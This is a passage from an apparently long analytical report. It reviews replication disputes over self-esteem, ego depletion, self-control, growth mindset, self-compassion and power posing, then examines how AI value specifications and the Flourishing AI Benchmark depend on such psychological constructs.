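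The results for income and loneliness fit Leary's idea of self-esteem as a gauge, since self-esteem mostly follows what happens to people. However, self-esteem also predicts later loneliness, which doesn't fit a pure gauge. These studies make it less likely that self-esteem has no effects at all, but they give little support to an effect as large as .10 on every outcome.

### Causes that linger

The random-intercept model controls only for causes that stay constant. It would not control for a boy being bullied for about a year, which could lower both his self-esteem and his marks below their usual levels at more than one measurement.

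It can create a false effect in much the same way as the calm home. Suppose that the model has removed everyone's usual level perfectly. Suppose also that the severity of bullying correlates −.60 with the departures in both self-esteem and marks, and .50 with its own severity a year later. Self-esteem and marks then correlate .36 at the same time and .18 a year apart, and marks correlate .18 with themselves. The prospective effect is

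(.18 − .36 × .18) / (1 − .36²) = .13,

although self-esteem does nothing to marks. The boy's marks are an imperfect sign of how badly he is being bullied, so his self-esteem adds information about the bullying, and therefore about next year's marks.

*Spurious effects in random-intercept cross-lagged panel models* (Sorjonen, Nilsonne and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the problem with 960 simulated datasets in which neither quality affected the other. The random-intercept model showed false effects whenever a temporary cause influenced both qualities and persisted from one measurement to the next. The effects grew as the cause became stronger or more persistent.

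They then reanalysed a study of 1,856 Dutch teenagers whose authors had suggested raising self-esteem to prevent problem eating. The random-intercept model again gave an effect of −.12 for self-esteem on emotional eating, but the effect of emotional eating on self-esteem was also −.12. A simpler method, which subtracts each person's average score, gave an effect of 0.00.

The simulations are more convincing than the reanalysis. The backward check has the same weakness here as before, and subtracting averages is unreliable with only three surveys, because each score helps to determine the average it is compared with. Sorjonen and his colleagues admit that their alternative methods are probably just as open to bias. They conclude that researchers should not claim a cause when the methods disagree. A study that controlled for bullying could rule out bullying, but not illness, quarrels with parents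 or anything else the researchers had not measured.

### Why experiments do not easily settle it

Random assignment controls for both calm homes and bullies, because on average it balances them across the groups. But researchers can't assign self-esteem itself, only something they hope will change it.

Orth and colleagues say that experiments which alter self-esteem substantially and resemble real life are difficult for practical and ethical reasons. For example, researchers cannot ethically make children despise themselves for a year to see how many become depressed. They can briefly lower adults' self-esteem by telling them they have failed a test, but this also puts them in a bad mood, and both effects may wear off within hours.

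Raising self-esteem is more acceptable than lowering it, but programmes that raise it seldom change self-esteem alone, as Leary and both reviews noted. A pupil whose tutor praises her may also cheer up, spend longer on the lesson and learn which of her methods are correct, and any of these could improve her marks. Philosophers call an intervention that changes several things at once "fat-handed", and Markus Eronen has argued that psychological interventions typically are.

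Experiments with bad results have the same problem. Forsyth and Kerr's self-worth messages lowered struggling students' marks, but they may have done so by making the students feel less responsible for their work rather than by raising self-esteem. Sorjonen and colleagues point out that trials have also failed to find conclusive effects of self-esteem on eating problems. But if a programme hardly changes self-esteem, its failure shows little about what self-esteem does.

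Measuring mood and study time as well does not fully solve the problem. Suppose the praised pupils whose self-esteem rose most also improved most in algebra. The researchers randomly assigned the praise but not each pupil's response to it, and pupils who were already starting to understand algebra may have found the praise easier to believe.

### A study that could separate the explanations

A better trial would use more than one way of raising self-esteem. All the pupils would get the same algebra lessons from the same tutor. One group would get nothing else. A second would also get messages meant to raise self-esteem, and a third would do a different self-esteem exercise, such as writing about times they had acted well. A fourth would get jokes and short videos that cheered them up as much as the messages did without changing how they saw themselves. Pilot studies would have to show that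 each method had its intended effect.

The trial would need to be large. If the messages raise self-esteem by half a standard deviation and the whole .10 is causal, marks rise by .05 of a standard deviation. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference between two groups, researchers need about 6,300 pupils in each, or about 3,200 if they adjust for earlier marks that correlate .70 with later ones. Even with that adjustment, four groups would take nearly 13,000 pupils, and more if researchers assigned whole schools rather than individual pupils. An AI tutor in wide use could reach that many pupils far more cheaply than a school programme.

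Examiners would mark the pupils' work without knowing which group each pupil was in. Researchers would measure self-esteem, mood and study time every term for at least two years, because an effect may take that long to appear or fade.

If self-esteem rose and stayed up in both self-esteem groups but marks did not, the best explanation of the earlier studies would be a shared cause, whether constant or lingering. If marks improved as much in the cheerful group as in the self-esteem groups, mood would be the likelier cause. If marks improved in proportion to gains in self-esteem in both self-esteem groups, and did not improve in the cheerful group, the evidence that self-esteem improves marks would be much stronger than it is now, although an unnoticed side effect of both methods could still explain the result. If both methods raised self-esteem equally but only the writing exercise improved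 marks, the developer should keep the exercise and stop adjusting the tutor to raise self-esteem.

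## Replication disputes over ego depletion, growth mindset and related ideas

A designer who gives up on self-esteem can look for a quality with better evidence behind it. Baumeister recommended self-control in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2005, two years after his review of self-esteem appeared. He advised charities, policymakers, parents and teachers: "Forget about self-esteem, and invest in self-control." He argued that a four-year-old's self-control predicts school achievement and popularity in early adulthood, and that low self-control is a major predictor of crime. He also thought that people who learn self-control in one area become more self-controlled in others. For example, people who had learned to manage their money also exercised more, smoked less and kept tidier houses.

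Baumeister's article relies mostly on research about trait self-control, or how self-controlled a person generally is. He is better known for ego depletion, a theory about what happens in the minutes after someone resists a temptation. That theory is now one of the most disputed in psychology, but even if it is false, self-controlled people may still live better lives.

### Ego depletion

Ego depletion is the theory that self-control draws on a limited resource, so that using it on one task leaves less for the next. In *Ego depletion* (1998), Baumeister and colleagues reported that people who had made themselves eat radishes instead of chocolates gave up sooner on unsolvable puzzles. Because a good enough reward restored people's performance, Baumeister later concluded that they were saving their remaining energy rather than running out of it.

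Hundreds of studies of ego depletion followed. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016) recall in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise* that their meta-analysis of published studies found an average effect of d = 0.62. An effect that large means that about 67 times in 100, someone who has just used self-control does worse than someone who hasn't. But another team found signs that small studies had inflated the average, and its corrected estimate was close to zero.

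Hagger and Chatzisarantis then led *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016), in which 23 laboratories ran the same experiment on 2,141 people. Preregistered means the researchers committed to their methods and analyses in advance. The effect was d = 0.04, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15.

Baumeister blamed the procedure. In *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, he recalls suggesting several procedures that had worked for him, but says the organizers rejected them all because they wanted something quick that a computer could administer. Discover's *The End of Ego Depletion Theory* grants that researchers had used the chosen task less than older ones, but doubts that Baumeister would have questioned the task if the results had been positive.

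The next large test addressed much of this complaint. Kathleen Vohs, who co-wrote the 2003 self-esteem review, led it, and experts on ego depletion proposed the tasks. *A Multi-Site Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021) covered 3,531 people in 36 laboratories. In 20 of these, people crossed out every letter "e" on a page, and then half of them had to follow a more complicated rule on a second page. They all then tried to trace three figures without lifting the pen, though two were impossible. In the other 16, people wrote about a recent trip, half of them without using the letters A or N, and then answered questions such as how many seeds a watermelon has.

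The effect was d = 0.06 and not statistically significant. The data were about four times more likely if there was no effect than if there was an effect of around 0.30, the size the team had predicted. However, the team's exclusion rules had removed 30 per cent of the sample. With everyone included, the effect was d = 0.08 and significant. Baumeister says that the journal's editor had the authors bury this result in an online supplement, but the article's abstract reports it.

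Vohs and colleagues give three possible readings of their results: that there is no effect, that its reliability is still unknown, or that it is real but small. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, say that the study doesn't settle the question. But it does limit how much the effect could matter, because people given the harder crossing-out rule gave up on the figures about 27 seconds sooner than the others, who kept going for nearly 17 minutes.

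Defenders mainly argue that the tasks in the failed replications didn't deplete anyone. A reanalysis of the 2016 data found that the first task had worked only slightly, but that to the extent it had, there was a significant effect. In 2021, the effect was larger among people who reported more fatigue. This is weak evidence, because researchers can randomly assign a task but not how tiring each person finds it. Vohs and colleagues also asked about fatigue only after the second task, when someone who had just given up on a puzzle had a reason to say that the first task had been tiring.

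The 2021 study also has a result that is hard for defenders of ego depletion to explain. People found writing without A or N far harder than ordinary writing (d = 3.09), while they found the complicated crossing-out rule only somewhat harder than the simple one (d = 0.46). If harder tasks deplete people more, the writing task should have had the larger effect, but it did not. However, the two groups of laboratories used different second tasks, so the effects aren't strictly comparable.

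The best evidence for defenders of ego depletion comes from *Revisiting Ego Depletion* (Dang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), which replaced the usual few minutes of effort with 30 to 40 minutes of a demanding task in which people had to look away from whatever flashed on the screen. They then took a test of how well they could hold back a response. Across 14 samples with 2,078 people, the effect was d = 0.31 to 0.35, with almost no variation between samples.

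Baumeister thinks this should settle the matter. Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist whose laboratory had failed to find the effect, accepts the result but disagrees that it settles the matter. In *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, he argues that Dang and colleagues have shown that long mental effort tires people, which researchers have known for a century. The original theory was that a few minutes of resisting chocolate would be enough to tire them. More than a thousand studies rest on that claim, and Inzlicht considers most of them no longer credible.

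Inzlicht has the better argument, and Baumeister now calls ego depletion a kind of fatigue. Baumeister also lists an earlier multi-laboratory study by Dang as a complete success. According to *On the robustness and replicability of the moderating influence of willpower mindset*, the effect in Dang's study was d = 0.10, which corresponds to a correlation of about .05. That is roughly half the average prospective effect of self-esteem, an effect that did not change Baumeister's mind about self-esteem, though Dang's study had the advantage of random assignment.

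### Trait self-control

Trait self-control rests on different evidence, much of it better than the evidence on self-esteem. The best-known study followed about a thousand children in Dunedin, New Zealand. As *Adolescent Self-Organization Predicts Midlife Memory in a Prospective Birth Cohort Study* summarizes it, children with less self-control grew up to have lower incomes, worse health and more criminal convictions. *Childhood Self-Control Predicts Smoking Throughout Life* (Daly, Egan and colleagues, 2016) used two British studies with 21,132 participants. Teachers rated the children's self-control, and the participants reported their own smoking decades later. Because the ratings and the smoking reports came from different people, a habit of describing oneself favourably can't explain the link between them.

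A calm home could still produce both self-control and good marks, just as it could produce both self-esteem and good marks. Moffitt and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing fraternal twins of the same sex, as described in *If the party is good, you can stay longer*. They found that the twin with poorer self-control at age 5 was more likely to do worse at school at 12. Twins share a home, so its general calmness can't explain the difference between them. However, fraternal twins differ genetically, and parents may treat them differently.

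Later research has also weakened other evidence in Baumeister's 2005 article. His claim about four-year-olds came from the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait for two. When Tyler Watts and colleagues repeated the analysis with a larger and more varied sample in 2018, the link between waiting and later achievement was half as strong. It shrank by another two-thirds once they adjusted for family background and early ability.

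It is also unclear what trait self-control consists of. In *The fable of state self-control*, Inzlicht and Brent Roberts accept that the trait predicts health, wealth and school achievement, but deny that resisting temptation from moment to moment is the reason. They suggest that successful people may plan ahead and meet fewer temptations, and they prefer to call the trait conscientiousness, according to the Carl R. Woese Institute for Genomic Biology. If they are right, leaving phones in another room would help pupils more than training them to resist using them.

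*Is it time to move beyond trait self-control?* goes further and asks whether the trait is needed at all. It cites studies in which over 85 per cent of the variation in people's success at self-control was within the same person, across goals and occasions, and one in which stable differences between people explained only 10 per cent of the effort they put into resisting a particular temptation. But a trait can matter a great deal over a lifetime even if it hardly shows on a single occasion. Suppose that stable differences explain 10 per cent of the variation on any one occasion and the rest is unrelated from one occasion to the next. If researchers average 100 occasions for each person, stable differences explain

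.10 / (.10 + .90 / 100) = .92,

or 92 per cent of the variation in the averages.

None of this shows that anyone can raise trait self-control, or that raising it would bring the benefits. In 2017, Malte Friese and colleagues pooled experiments on self-control training and found an average effect of about 0.30 standard deviations, which shrank when they adjusted for unpublished failures. Most of these experiments lasted only weeks. Baumeister had warned against inferring from a correlation that boosting self-esteem would help, and the same warning applies to self-control.

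### Growth mindset

Veronika Job, Carol Dweck and Gregory Walton proposed in 2010 that ego depletion affects only people who believe willpower is limited. The original finding came from 60 people, and Vohs and colleagues found no evidence of it in their much larger sample. But Dweck's main theory, growth mindset, has better support.

Growth mindset is the belief that people can develop their intelligence. In Dweck's theory, pupils who hold it treat a failed test as a sign that they need to work harder or try another method, while pupils who think intelligence is fixed take failure as proof that they lack ability and avoid difficult work that might reveal this again. Interventions usually teach pupils that the brain grows stronger with effort, then ask them to explain the idea to someone else.

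In 2018, Sisk and colleagues pooled 273 effect sizes from more than 365,000 people and found that growth mindset correlated only .10 with academic achievement. They also pooled 43 effect sizes from growth mindset interventions and found an average effect on achievement of d = 0.08. Both figures are far too small to support the claims that had made the theory famous, though pupils from poor families or at risk of failing seemed to benefit more from the interventions.

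The 2019 US national trial, led by David Yeager, tested that possibility. About 12,000 ninth-graders in a nationally representative sample of public schools took either an online growth mindset course of less than an hour or a similar course about the brain. The researchers had predicted that lower-achieving pupils would benefit. Those pupils' grade averages rose by 0.10 points on a scale where an A is worth 4, the equivalent of moving from a C to a B in one course out of ten. The effect was larger in schools where other pupils welcomed challenges.

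A trial in 101 primary schools in England, also reported in 2019, trained teachers to encourage a growth mindset for eight weeks and found no additional progress in reading or mathematics. Many teachers in the comparison schools already knew about growth mindset, which may have hidden a small effect.

Two meta-analyses published in the same journal in 2023 then reached different conclusions. Macnamara and Burgoyne pooled 63 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.05. In the six studies they rated highest for quality, it was 0.02 and not significant. They also found that authors with a financial interest in growth mindset reported larger effects. Burnette and colleagues focused on people who should benefit according to the theory, in studies that delivered the intervention properly, and found an effect of 0.14 on academic outcomes. They expected effects in future studies of such people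 to range from −0.08 to 0.35.

The two teams were largely answering different questions. If an intervention raises the marks of a struggling third of pupils by 0.14 of a standard deviation and does nothing for the rest, the average effect is a third of that, or about 0.05, which is Macnamara and Burgoyne's figure. Researchers who choose subgroups after seeing the results can mistake chance for a real effect, but Yeager's team had named theirs in advance. The evidence therefore favours a small real effect on struggling pupils, and gives little reason to expect one for everyone.

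### Self-compassion

Psychologists have also proposed replacing self-esteem with self-compassion. Kristin Neff, who introduced it into research in 2003, defines it as treating oneself kindly after a failure, seeing failure as part of being human, and noticing painful feelings without being carried away by them. It doesn't require a person to be good at anything, so in theory it avoids the conceit that sometimes comes with high self-esteem. In a large survey that Neff and Vonk published in 2009, narcissism was associated with self-esteem but not with self-compassion.

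In an experiment directly relevant to the AI tutor, Breines and Chen (2012) gave students a difficult test and then encouraged some of them to be compassionate toward themselves about it. These students studied longer for a second test than students who received a message meant to raise their self-esteem. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single laboratory experiment with students that measured study time rather than lasting achievement.

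The main doubt about self-compassion research concerns Neff's questionnaire, which has 26 statements. Half describe kindness toward oneself, and half describe harsh self-judgement, isolation and dwelling on one's faults, which researchers score in reverse. Muris and Petrocchi found in 2017 that the negative half was linked to psychological problems much more strongly than the positive half was. Other researchers found the negative half almost indistinguishable from neuroticism. If so, much of the link between self-compassion and good mental health may only show that people who feel bad in one way also feel bad in others. Neff replies that kindness and harshness toward oneself belong on one dimension, and an analysis of 20 samples supported her use of a total score.

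Randomized trials avoid part of this problem. Ferrari and colleagues pooled 27 of them in 2019 and found that self-compassion programmes moderately reduced depression, anxiety and stress. But many trials compared the programme with a waiting list, and the programmes often included meditation or other therapy, so the benefits may well have little to do with self-compassion.

### Power posing

Power posing's effect on how people reported feeling has replicated better than its effect on their hormones. In 2010 Carney, Cuddy and Yap had 42 people spend two minutes in either expansive poses, such as leaning back with their feet on a desk, or cramped ones. Those in expansive poses reported feeling more powerful and accepted a gamble more often. Their testosterone also rose, and their cortisol, a stress hormone, fell.

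Ranehill and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2015 with 200 people. Expansive poses again made people feel more powerful, but had no effect on hormones or risk-taking. Carney announced in 2016 that she no longer believed the effects were real. A 2017 analysis of six preregistered studies nevertheless found strong evidence for the effect on felt power. The evidence was weaker among people who had never heard of power posing, so some participants may have known what they were supposed to feel.

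Later research has mostly found the same pattern. A 2022 meta-analysis covering nearly 10,000 people found that posture affected feelings but not hormones. It also found effects on behaviour, but these looked less reliable because of publication bias. Few of the studies included a neutral pose, so it is hard to tell whether standing tall makes people feel stronger or slumping makes them feel weaker.

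### Kinds of failure

These theories went wrong in different ways, so a designer who had based a value target on one of them would need a response specific to that theory.

| What went wrong | Example | What to do with a target built on it |
|---|---|---|
| The effect does not recur | Power posing's effect on hormones; depletion after a few minutes of effort | Drop it, unless people value the quality for itself |
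| The effect recurs but is small or confined to some people | Growth mindset | Keep it for the people it helps, if it is cheap |
| The scale may not measure what it claims | Self-compassion | Stop adjusting the system to raise scores, and measure the benefit directly |
| The concept lumps different things together | Trait self-control | Choose the part that does the work, such as planning |

Some cases belong in more than one row. The ego depletion effect reappears after 40 minutes of hard work, but the concept may then add nothing to ordinary fatigue. A tutor that offered pupils a break after 40 minutes would have better support than one that spared them every small act of restraint, which would be following the discredited version. Self-esteem has a small effect at best, and the concept groups secure people with conceited ones.

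If a growth mindset lesson produces no average gain across a school, a developer may remove it even though it was helping struggling pupils. But if the lesson never had an effect, a developer who keeps looking for a subgroup that it helps will probably find one by chance.

Lumping different traits into one vague concept is easy to miss because a measure of that concept can still perform very well statistically. *Childhood Self-Control and Unemployment Throughout the Life Span* describes self-control in terms of paying attention, persisting at tasks and suppressing bad behaviour. A total score may predict employment even if only persistence matters. An AI tutor told to raise the total could then do so by making pupils quieter.

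### How often such constructs fail

Psychology as a whole is probably sounder than these cases suggest. *Psychology Research Is Mostly Fine*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that the replication crisis mainly affected social psychology, and above all social priming, the study of how trivial cues supposedly change behaviour. Social psychology fills one of the 16 chapters in the introductory textbook the essay examines. Most psychologists study things like memory, perception, brain injuries or addiction, and their work rarely makes headlines.

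In 2015 a large collaboration repeated 100 studies from three leading journals and replicated only 36 per cent of them. *The Replication Crisis in Psychology* (Nielsen, 2026) gives rates of 23 to 29 per cent for social psychology and 48 to 53 per cent for cognitive psychology. With so few journals sampled, the figures may not hold for psychology in general.

Replication projects run across many laboratories have gone even worse for social psychology. Baumeister, Bushman and Tice (2023), in *Multi-Site Replications in Social Psychology*, found 36 such projects, of which four succeeded and 27 failed completely. They suspect that the method is biased toward failure, because researchers with no stake in the result may not bother to engage their participants. Some of the replications had failed to produce the state they were supposed to study. Researchers also tend to choose famous or doubtful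 findings for these projects, so the 11 per cent success rate probably underestimates the rate for social psychology as a whole.

Research on stable differences between people has replicated much better. In 2019, Christopher Soto used large samples to retest 78 published links between personality traits and life outcomes, and 87 per cent replicated. The effects were on average about three-quarters as strong as originally reported. Self-esteem, self-control and growth mindset likewise all still correlate with the outcomes they were supposed to improve.

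A designer needs the stronger claim that raising the quality improves the outcome, and most of the problems concern that claim. The essay's defence of psychology offers little reassurance. According to the essay, surprising, widely publicized results on matters of public interest are the most likely to fail to replicate, and designers usually hear of a construct only after it has been widely publicized.

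Judging by Soto's results, a published correlation between a trait and a life outcome has perhaps a one-in-eight chance of failing to replicate. The chance is probably between one-half and three-quarters for a claim that changing a popular psychological quality brings some wider benefit, judging by the 2015 project. Even when such an effect is real, it is likely to be smaller than first reported. Replications in that project found effects about half the original size on average, and the estimated effect of growth mindset interventions has shrunk at least as much.

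## AI value specifications that rely on psychological constructs

Some proposals for AI already include claims about popular psychological qualities. Most aim at well-being or flourishing, with self-esteem as at most one item on a long list. One proposal lists self-esteem as a separate value, and it shows how widely a single construct can influence the other values in a system.

### An ethics calculator

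In 2023 and 2024, Sean Sweeney described on public forums an "ethics calculator", a set of formulas meant to help an AI find the most ethical option in any situation. It is one person's exploratory project, which he presents as unfinished. He intends it for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

The calculator measures utility as net positive experience, which is roughly the good experiences people have minus the bad ones, including later effects. Taking heroin for the first time may feel good, but the addiction that follows counts against it. The calculator treats each level on the pain scale as ten times as bad as the one below, and a year at level seven as being as bad as death. It weighs pain at least 1,000 times as heavily as comparable pleasure. Sweeney says he chose the relative weights to match his intuitions.

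Sweeney believes that people with higher self-esteem experience more of life as positive. When they lose a job, they may be excited about what comes next, while someone with low self-esteem takes the loss personally and gets depressed. An action that raises self-esteem therefore improves a person's later experiences, and the calculator has to count that improvement.

Sweeney divides self-esteem into five levels according to how much responsibility people take for their actions and emotions. People at level 1 take none. At level 2 they take a little for their actions, at level 3 they take some for both, and at level 4 they take responsibility for most of their actions and emotions. People at level 5 take full responsibility for both, and are also grateful and joyous.

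An AI using the calculator would check each option against a list of 55 kinds of change, which Sweeney calls value destructions and value builds. The list runs from existential risks and human deaths to the death of a plant. Sweeney classes denying responsibility, and so lowering one's self-esteem, as a destruction (entry 19) and taking responsibility, and so building self-esteem, as a build (entry 20). The AI would add up the expected weights for each option and, when people's rights were at stake, generally choose the option with the highest total.

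Sweeney also suggests instructing an AGI in ordinary language to maximize, or nearly maximize, people's net positive experiences. The instruction would add that such experiences generally increase when people respect rights, gain self-esteem by taking more responsibility, have more options and go against their consciences less often. The AGI could ask users whether they wanted help with their self-esteem and encourage those who said yes to take more responsibility.

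The developer of the AI tutor believed that self-esteem improves schoolwork but never told the tutor so. Sweeney would give the AGI both the goal and the theory. If the theory is false, the AGI starts with a false belief, but it could notice the error because the instruction presents self-esteem only as a means to positive experiences. By contrast, the list of 55 changes gives self-esteem its own weight, which stays the same until somebody changes it.

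### Setting the benefit to zero

To see which parts of the calculator depend on self-esteem, suppose researchers found that it hardly affects how people experience their lives. Present evidence doesn't show this, and even Baumeister and his colleagues thought that self-esteem probably makes people happier.

Most of the 55 entries would stay as they are, since death, injury and theft are bad regardless of what effects self-esteem has. Even entries 19 and 20 might keep much of their weight. Sweeney thinks responsible people also have clearer consciences, do less damage and do more good, and this could be true even if self-esteem had no effect.

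Other parts of the list would change even though they don't mention self-esteem. It counts sadistic pleasure and freely chosen masochistic pain as destructions. When a commenter objected that sane, intelligent people enjoy such things, Sweeney explained that he meant only cases that involve self-loathing, which lower self-esteem. If lower self-esteem did no harm, a masochist's pleasure would count as a good unless Sweeney's other objection, that it sets a bad example, outweighed it.

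Animals would lose some protection. Their experiences matter in the calculator only through the humans who care about them. One of Sweeney's reasons for not killing animals needlessly is that such killing keeps people's self-esteem low, whether or not they realize it. His reasons based on empathy and conscience would remain. Sweeney also uses self-esteem to explain why people may put their own families before strangers.

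The least obvious change concerns blame. Sweeney gives a person's right to life the weight

1,000,000 × (1 − h × c) / (1 + 9,999 × h),

where h is how far the person is already in harm's way, from 0 to 1, and c is how far they are to blame for being there. For someone in no danger, the weight is 1,000,000. For someone who will certainly die unless another person steps in, h is 1 and the weight is 100 × (1 − c). A blameless person in that position has a weight of 100 and a person who is half to blame has a weight of 50, so the calculator treats the rights of two half-culpable people as equal to those of one blameless person. Sweeney's reasons for this discount are that it discourages people from getting into danger and that encouraging responsibility raises their self-esteem. Without the second reason, the discount should probably be smaller. He also gives support for responsibility as one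 reason for weighting pain so heavily.

It would be hard to work out how much smaller any of these weights should be, because Sweeney chose them by feel and none has a separate part for self-esteem that he could subtract.

His advice to people who want to do good would change most. He suggests that teaching personal responsibility and raising self-esteem in rich countries, an idea similar to one from California in 1986, may be among the most effective ways to help others, depending on the cost.

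### Sweeney's reply to the research

When a commenter pointed Sweeney to a review of the research on self-esteem, he replied that most people, including researchers, don't have a good grasp of what self-esteem is or what raises it. He expected praise to have a weak effect on self-esteem and responsibility to have a strong one. His view was closest to Branden's, who thought that people earn self-esteem through practices such as taking responsibility. Because many researchers don't use this conception, Sweeney tended not to trust their findings about the effects of self-esteem. He added that he hadn't searched hard for studies that do use it, but should.

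None of the ten statements on the Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale mentions responsibility, and a person who blames everyone else for their failures can get the highest score. Studies that use the scale therefore don't test whether self-esteem in Sweeney's sense improves people's lives.

But if Rosenberg's scale measures the wrong thing, Sweeney can't cite the favourable evidence either, including the scale's correlation with life satisfaction and the studies in which it predicts less depression. His listed sources on self-esteem are mostly self-help books and online courses, which may be wise but don't show that his version of self-esteem has the effects he claims.

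His five levels would also be difficult to test. People at level 5 are joyous by definition, so finding them happier than people at level 1 would prove little. Researchers would have to measure responsibility without asking about mood, then see whether it predicted mood later. It might not, since a woman who holds herself responsible for her parents' divorce takes on a great deal of responsibility and may be miserable. Sweeney could reply that she has not taken responsibility for her emotions, by which he means recognizing that she can change them at will and choose to feel good about herself. But if people at the higher levels are those who succeed in feeling good, finding that they have more positive experiences would still prove little.

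### Well-being in ordinary words

The leading AI companies describe what is good for users much more loosely. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the values the company wants its Claude models to have. They ask Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, without being paternalistic or dishonest. For example, if a user says their boss will fire them unless their code works, Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to address it.

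Askell and colleagues also want Claude to avoid sycophancy and not to encourage people to rely on it in ways that are bad for them. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but someone who has said they want to improve their programming might not endorse relying on Claude in this way. When people turn to Claude for emotional support, it should provide that support while showing that it cares about their having other sources of support.

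In Claude's constitution, Anthropic writes that Claude can draw on "humanity's accumulated wisdom" to judge what is good for people. For example, people generally regard flattery, manipulation and encouraging isolation as corrosive, moralizing as disrespectful, and honesty and support for someone's growth as signs of real care. These passages use the words "wellbeing" and "flourishing", as psychologists do, but they don't depend on any questionnaire, so Anthropic could leave them unchanged even if every flourishing scale turned out to be invalid.

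Accumulated wisdom contains psychological claims, and some of them are wrong. Around 1990, many Californian teachers and counsellors would have said it included the belief that low self-esteem leads to drug abuse and crime. A language model's training text probably includes decades of self-help books and advice columns, so the model may well have absorbed that belief along with better ones. A vague instruction to promote well-being keeps a company from depending on one theory, but the model then has to use theories of its own.

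Askell and colleagues openly state one causal theory, about Claude rather than its users. They think training a model to behave in a narrow way often changes its broader understanding of what it is. If Claude learned always to recommend professional help, even when this didn't serve the person, it might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping. Anthropic can test this theory by training models in different ways and comparing them, which is far easier than finding out what self-esteem does to children. Askell and colleagues expect some of their current thinking to look misguided later and intend to revise the document.

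OpenAI describes its equivalent document, the Model Spec, as its formal framework for model behaviour (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). In the February 2025 version, OpenAI asked the assistant to push back politely when a request went against the user's best interests. OpenAI has also said that its models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. Laukkonen and colleagues report that in a December 2025 update, OpenAI told models to love humanity, be curious and be warm.

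These passages describe how the assistant should behave more than what state of mind its users should be in. They therefore rely less on psychological claims that could be wrong, although an assistant still needs some idea of a person's best interests to recognize a request that goes against them.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec. A model could do well on such tests without making anyone's life better.

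According to Laukkonen and colleagues, OpenAI also surveyed more than a thousand people around the world and changed parts of the Spec where respondents' views differed from its policies, though it rejected some proposals as too risky. Public support, which the self-esteem movement had plenty of, can make a value target more legitimate, but it doesn't show that the target will do people good.

### Flourishing as a score

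In July 2025 the company Gloo released the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which scores AI models out of 100 on how well they support human flourishing. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh et al., 2025) describes the benchmark's 1,229 questions, which cover seven dimensions: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith.

More than three-quarters of the questions have a correct answer, such as which hormone links obesity to endometrial cancer. The rest ask for advice, such as how to tell whether one is becoming too isolated. A second language model, acting as an expert, scores the advice by answering 25 questions about it, such as whether it takes long-term effects into account. Judges for other dimensions also score the advice if they rate it as relevant to their dimension. Advice on retirement savings that recommends talking to one's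 family can therefore receive a score for relationships.

This gives each dimension three scores: one for correct answers, one for advice on its own questions and one for advice on other questions. The benchmark combines the three with a geometric mean, then combines the seven dimension scores the same way. The geometric mean of seven numbers is the seventh root of their product. Hilliard and colleagues chose this method so that a model could not make up for a weak dimension with a strong one.

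Suppose a model scores 80 on six dimensions and 20 on the seventh. Its ordinary average is

(6 × 80 + 20) / 7 = 71,

but its geometric mean is

(80⁶ × 20)^(1/7) = 66.

The developer now has time to improve one dimension by ten points. Raising a strong dimension from 80 to 90 adds 1.1 points to the geometric mean, while raising the weak one from 20 to 30 adds 3.9. With an ordinary average, either change would add 1.4.

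This is reasonable if all seven dimensions are essential to a good life and the benchmark measures them well. Few people would say that a rich but desperately lonely man is flourishing. But a dimension can also score low because it is badly defined or measured, and the geometric mean then gives it more influence than the sound ones.

Faith was the weakest dimension in the published results, which cover 28 models available by mid-2025. OpenAI's o3 had the highest overall score, 72, but it scored only 43 on faith, compared with 66 to 88 on the other dimensions. Its overall score would have been 78 without the faith dimension.

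Faith is also the dimension that Hilliard and colleagues have the most difficulty justifying. They took the other six from Tyler VanderWeele, who directs the Human Flourishing Program at Harvard. He chose his five main domains because nearly everyone wants them for their own sake, and added financial stability because it helps people keep the others. He thought of religious community as a pathway to flourishing, like family or work, rather than a main component of it. Hilliard and colleagues made faith a dimension after research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture, found that people who belong to an active church tend to flourish more.

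That finding is a correlation, and even if faith does cause flourishing, this would make it a means to flourishing, not a component of it. The tutor's developer took a similar step by choosing self-esteem as the target in order to improve marks. Hilliard and colleagues have a better argument, which is that for many religious people, communion with God is part of what flourishing means. This is a good reason for an AI to help religious users with their faith, but a weaker one for scoring its advice to everyone else by the same standard. Gloo's own interests may have played a part, since BigDATAwire's *Gloo Releases Flourishing AI Benchmark to Evaluate LLM Impact on Human Well-Being* (2025) describes it as a technology platform "serving the faith ecosystem".

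The scoring could change what models say to people who haven't asked about religion. On faith, o3 scored 74 on factual questions, 43 on requests for spiritual advice and 25 on advice about other subjects. Doubling the last score would raise o3's overall score from about 72 to 74, and one way to do this would be to put more religion into answers about money or health. About 40 per cent of the points a judge can award depend on whether an answer refers to, or agrees with, the principles of the judge's dimension.

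The benchmark has problems outside faith too. Two measures of the same construct should roughly agree, but models averaged 32 on the factual questions about character and 87 on the advice. GPT-4o mini got only 6 per cent of the factual questions right. The example question that Hilliard and colleagues print has four possible answers, so guessing should get about 25 per cent, and something other than moral knowledge must have affected the score. GPT-4o mini was also one of the judges of the other models' advice.

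The marking scheme also seems to contain a mistake. The judge's total is supposed to reach 32.5 points, which the benchmark converts to 100, but the positive weights in the published list add up to 30.25. Perfect advice would therefore score only 93. The highest average any model got for advice in one dimension was 92, so some models that appeared to have room for improvement may have had almost none.

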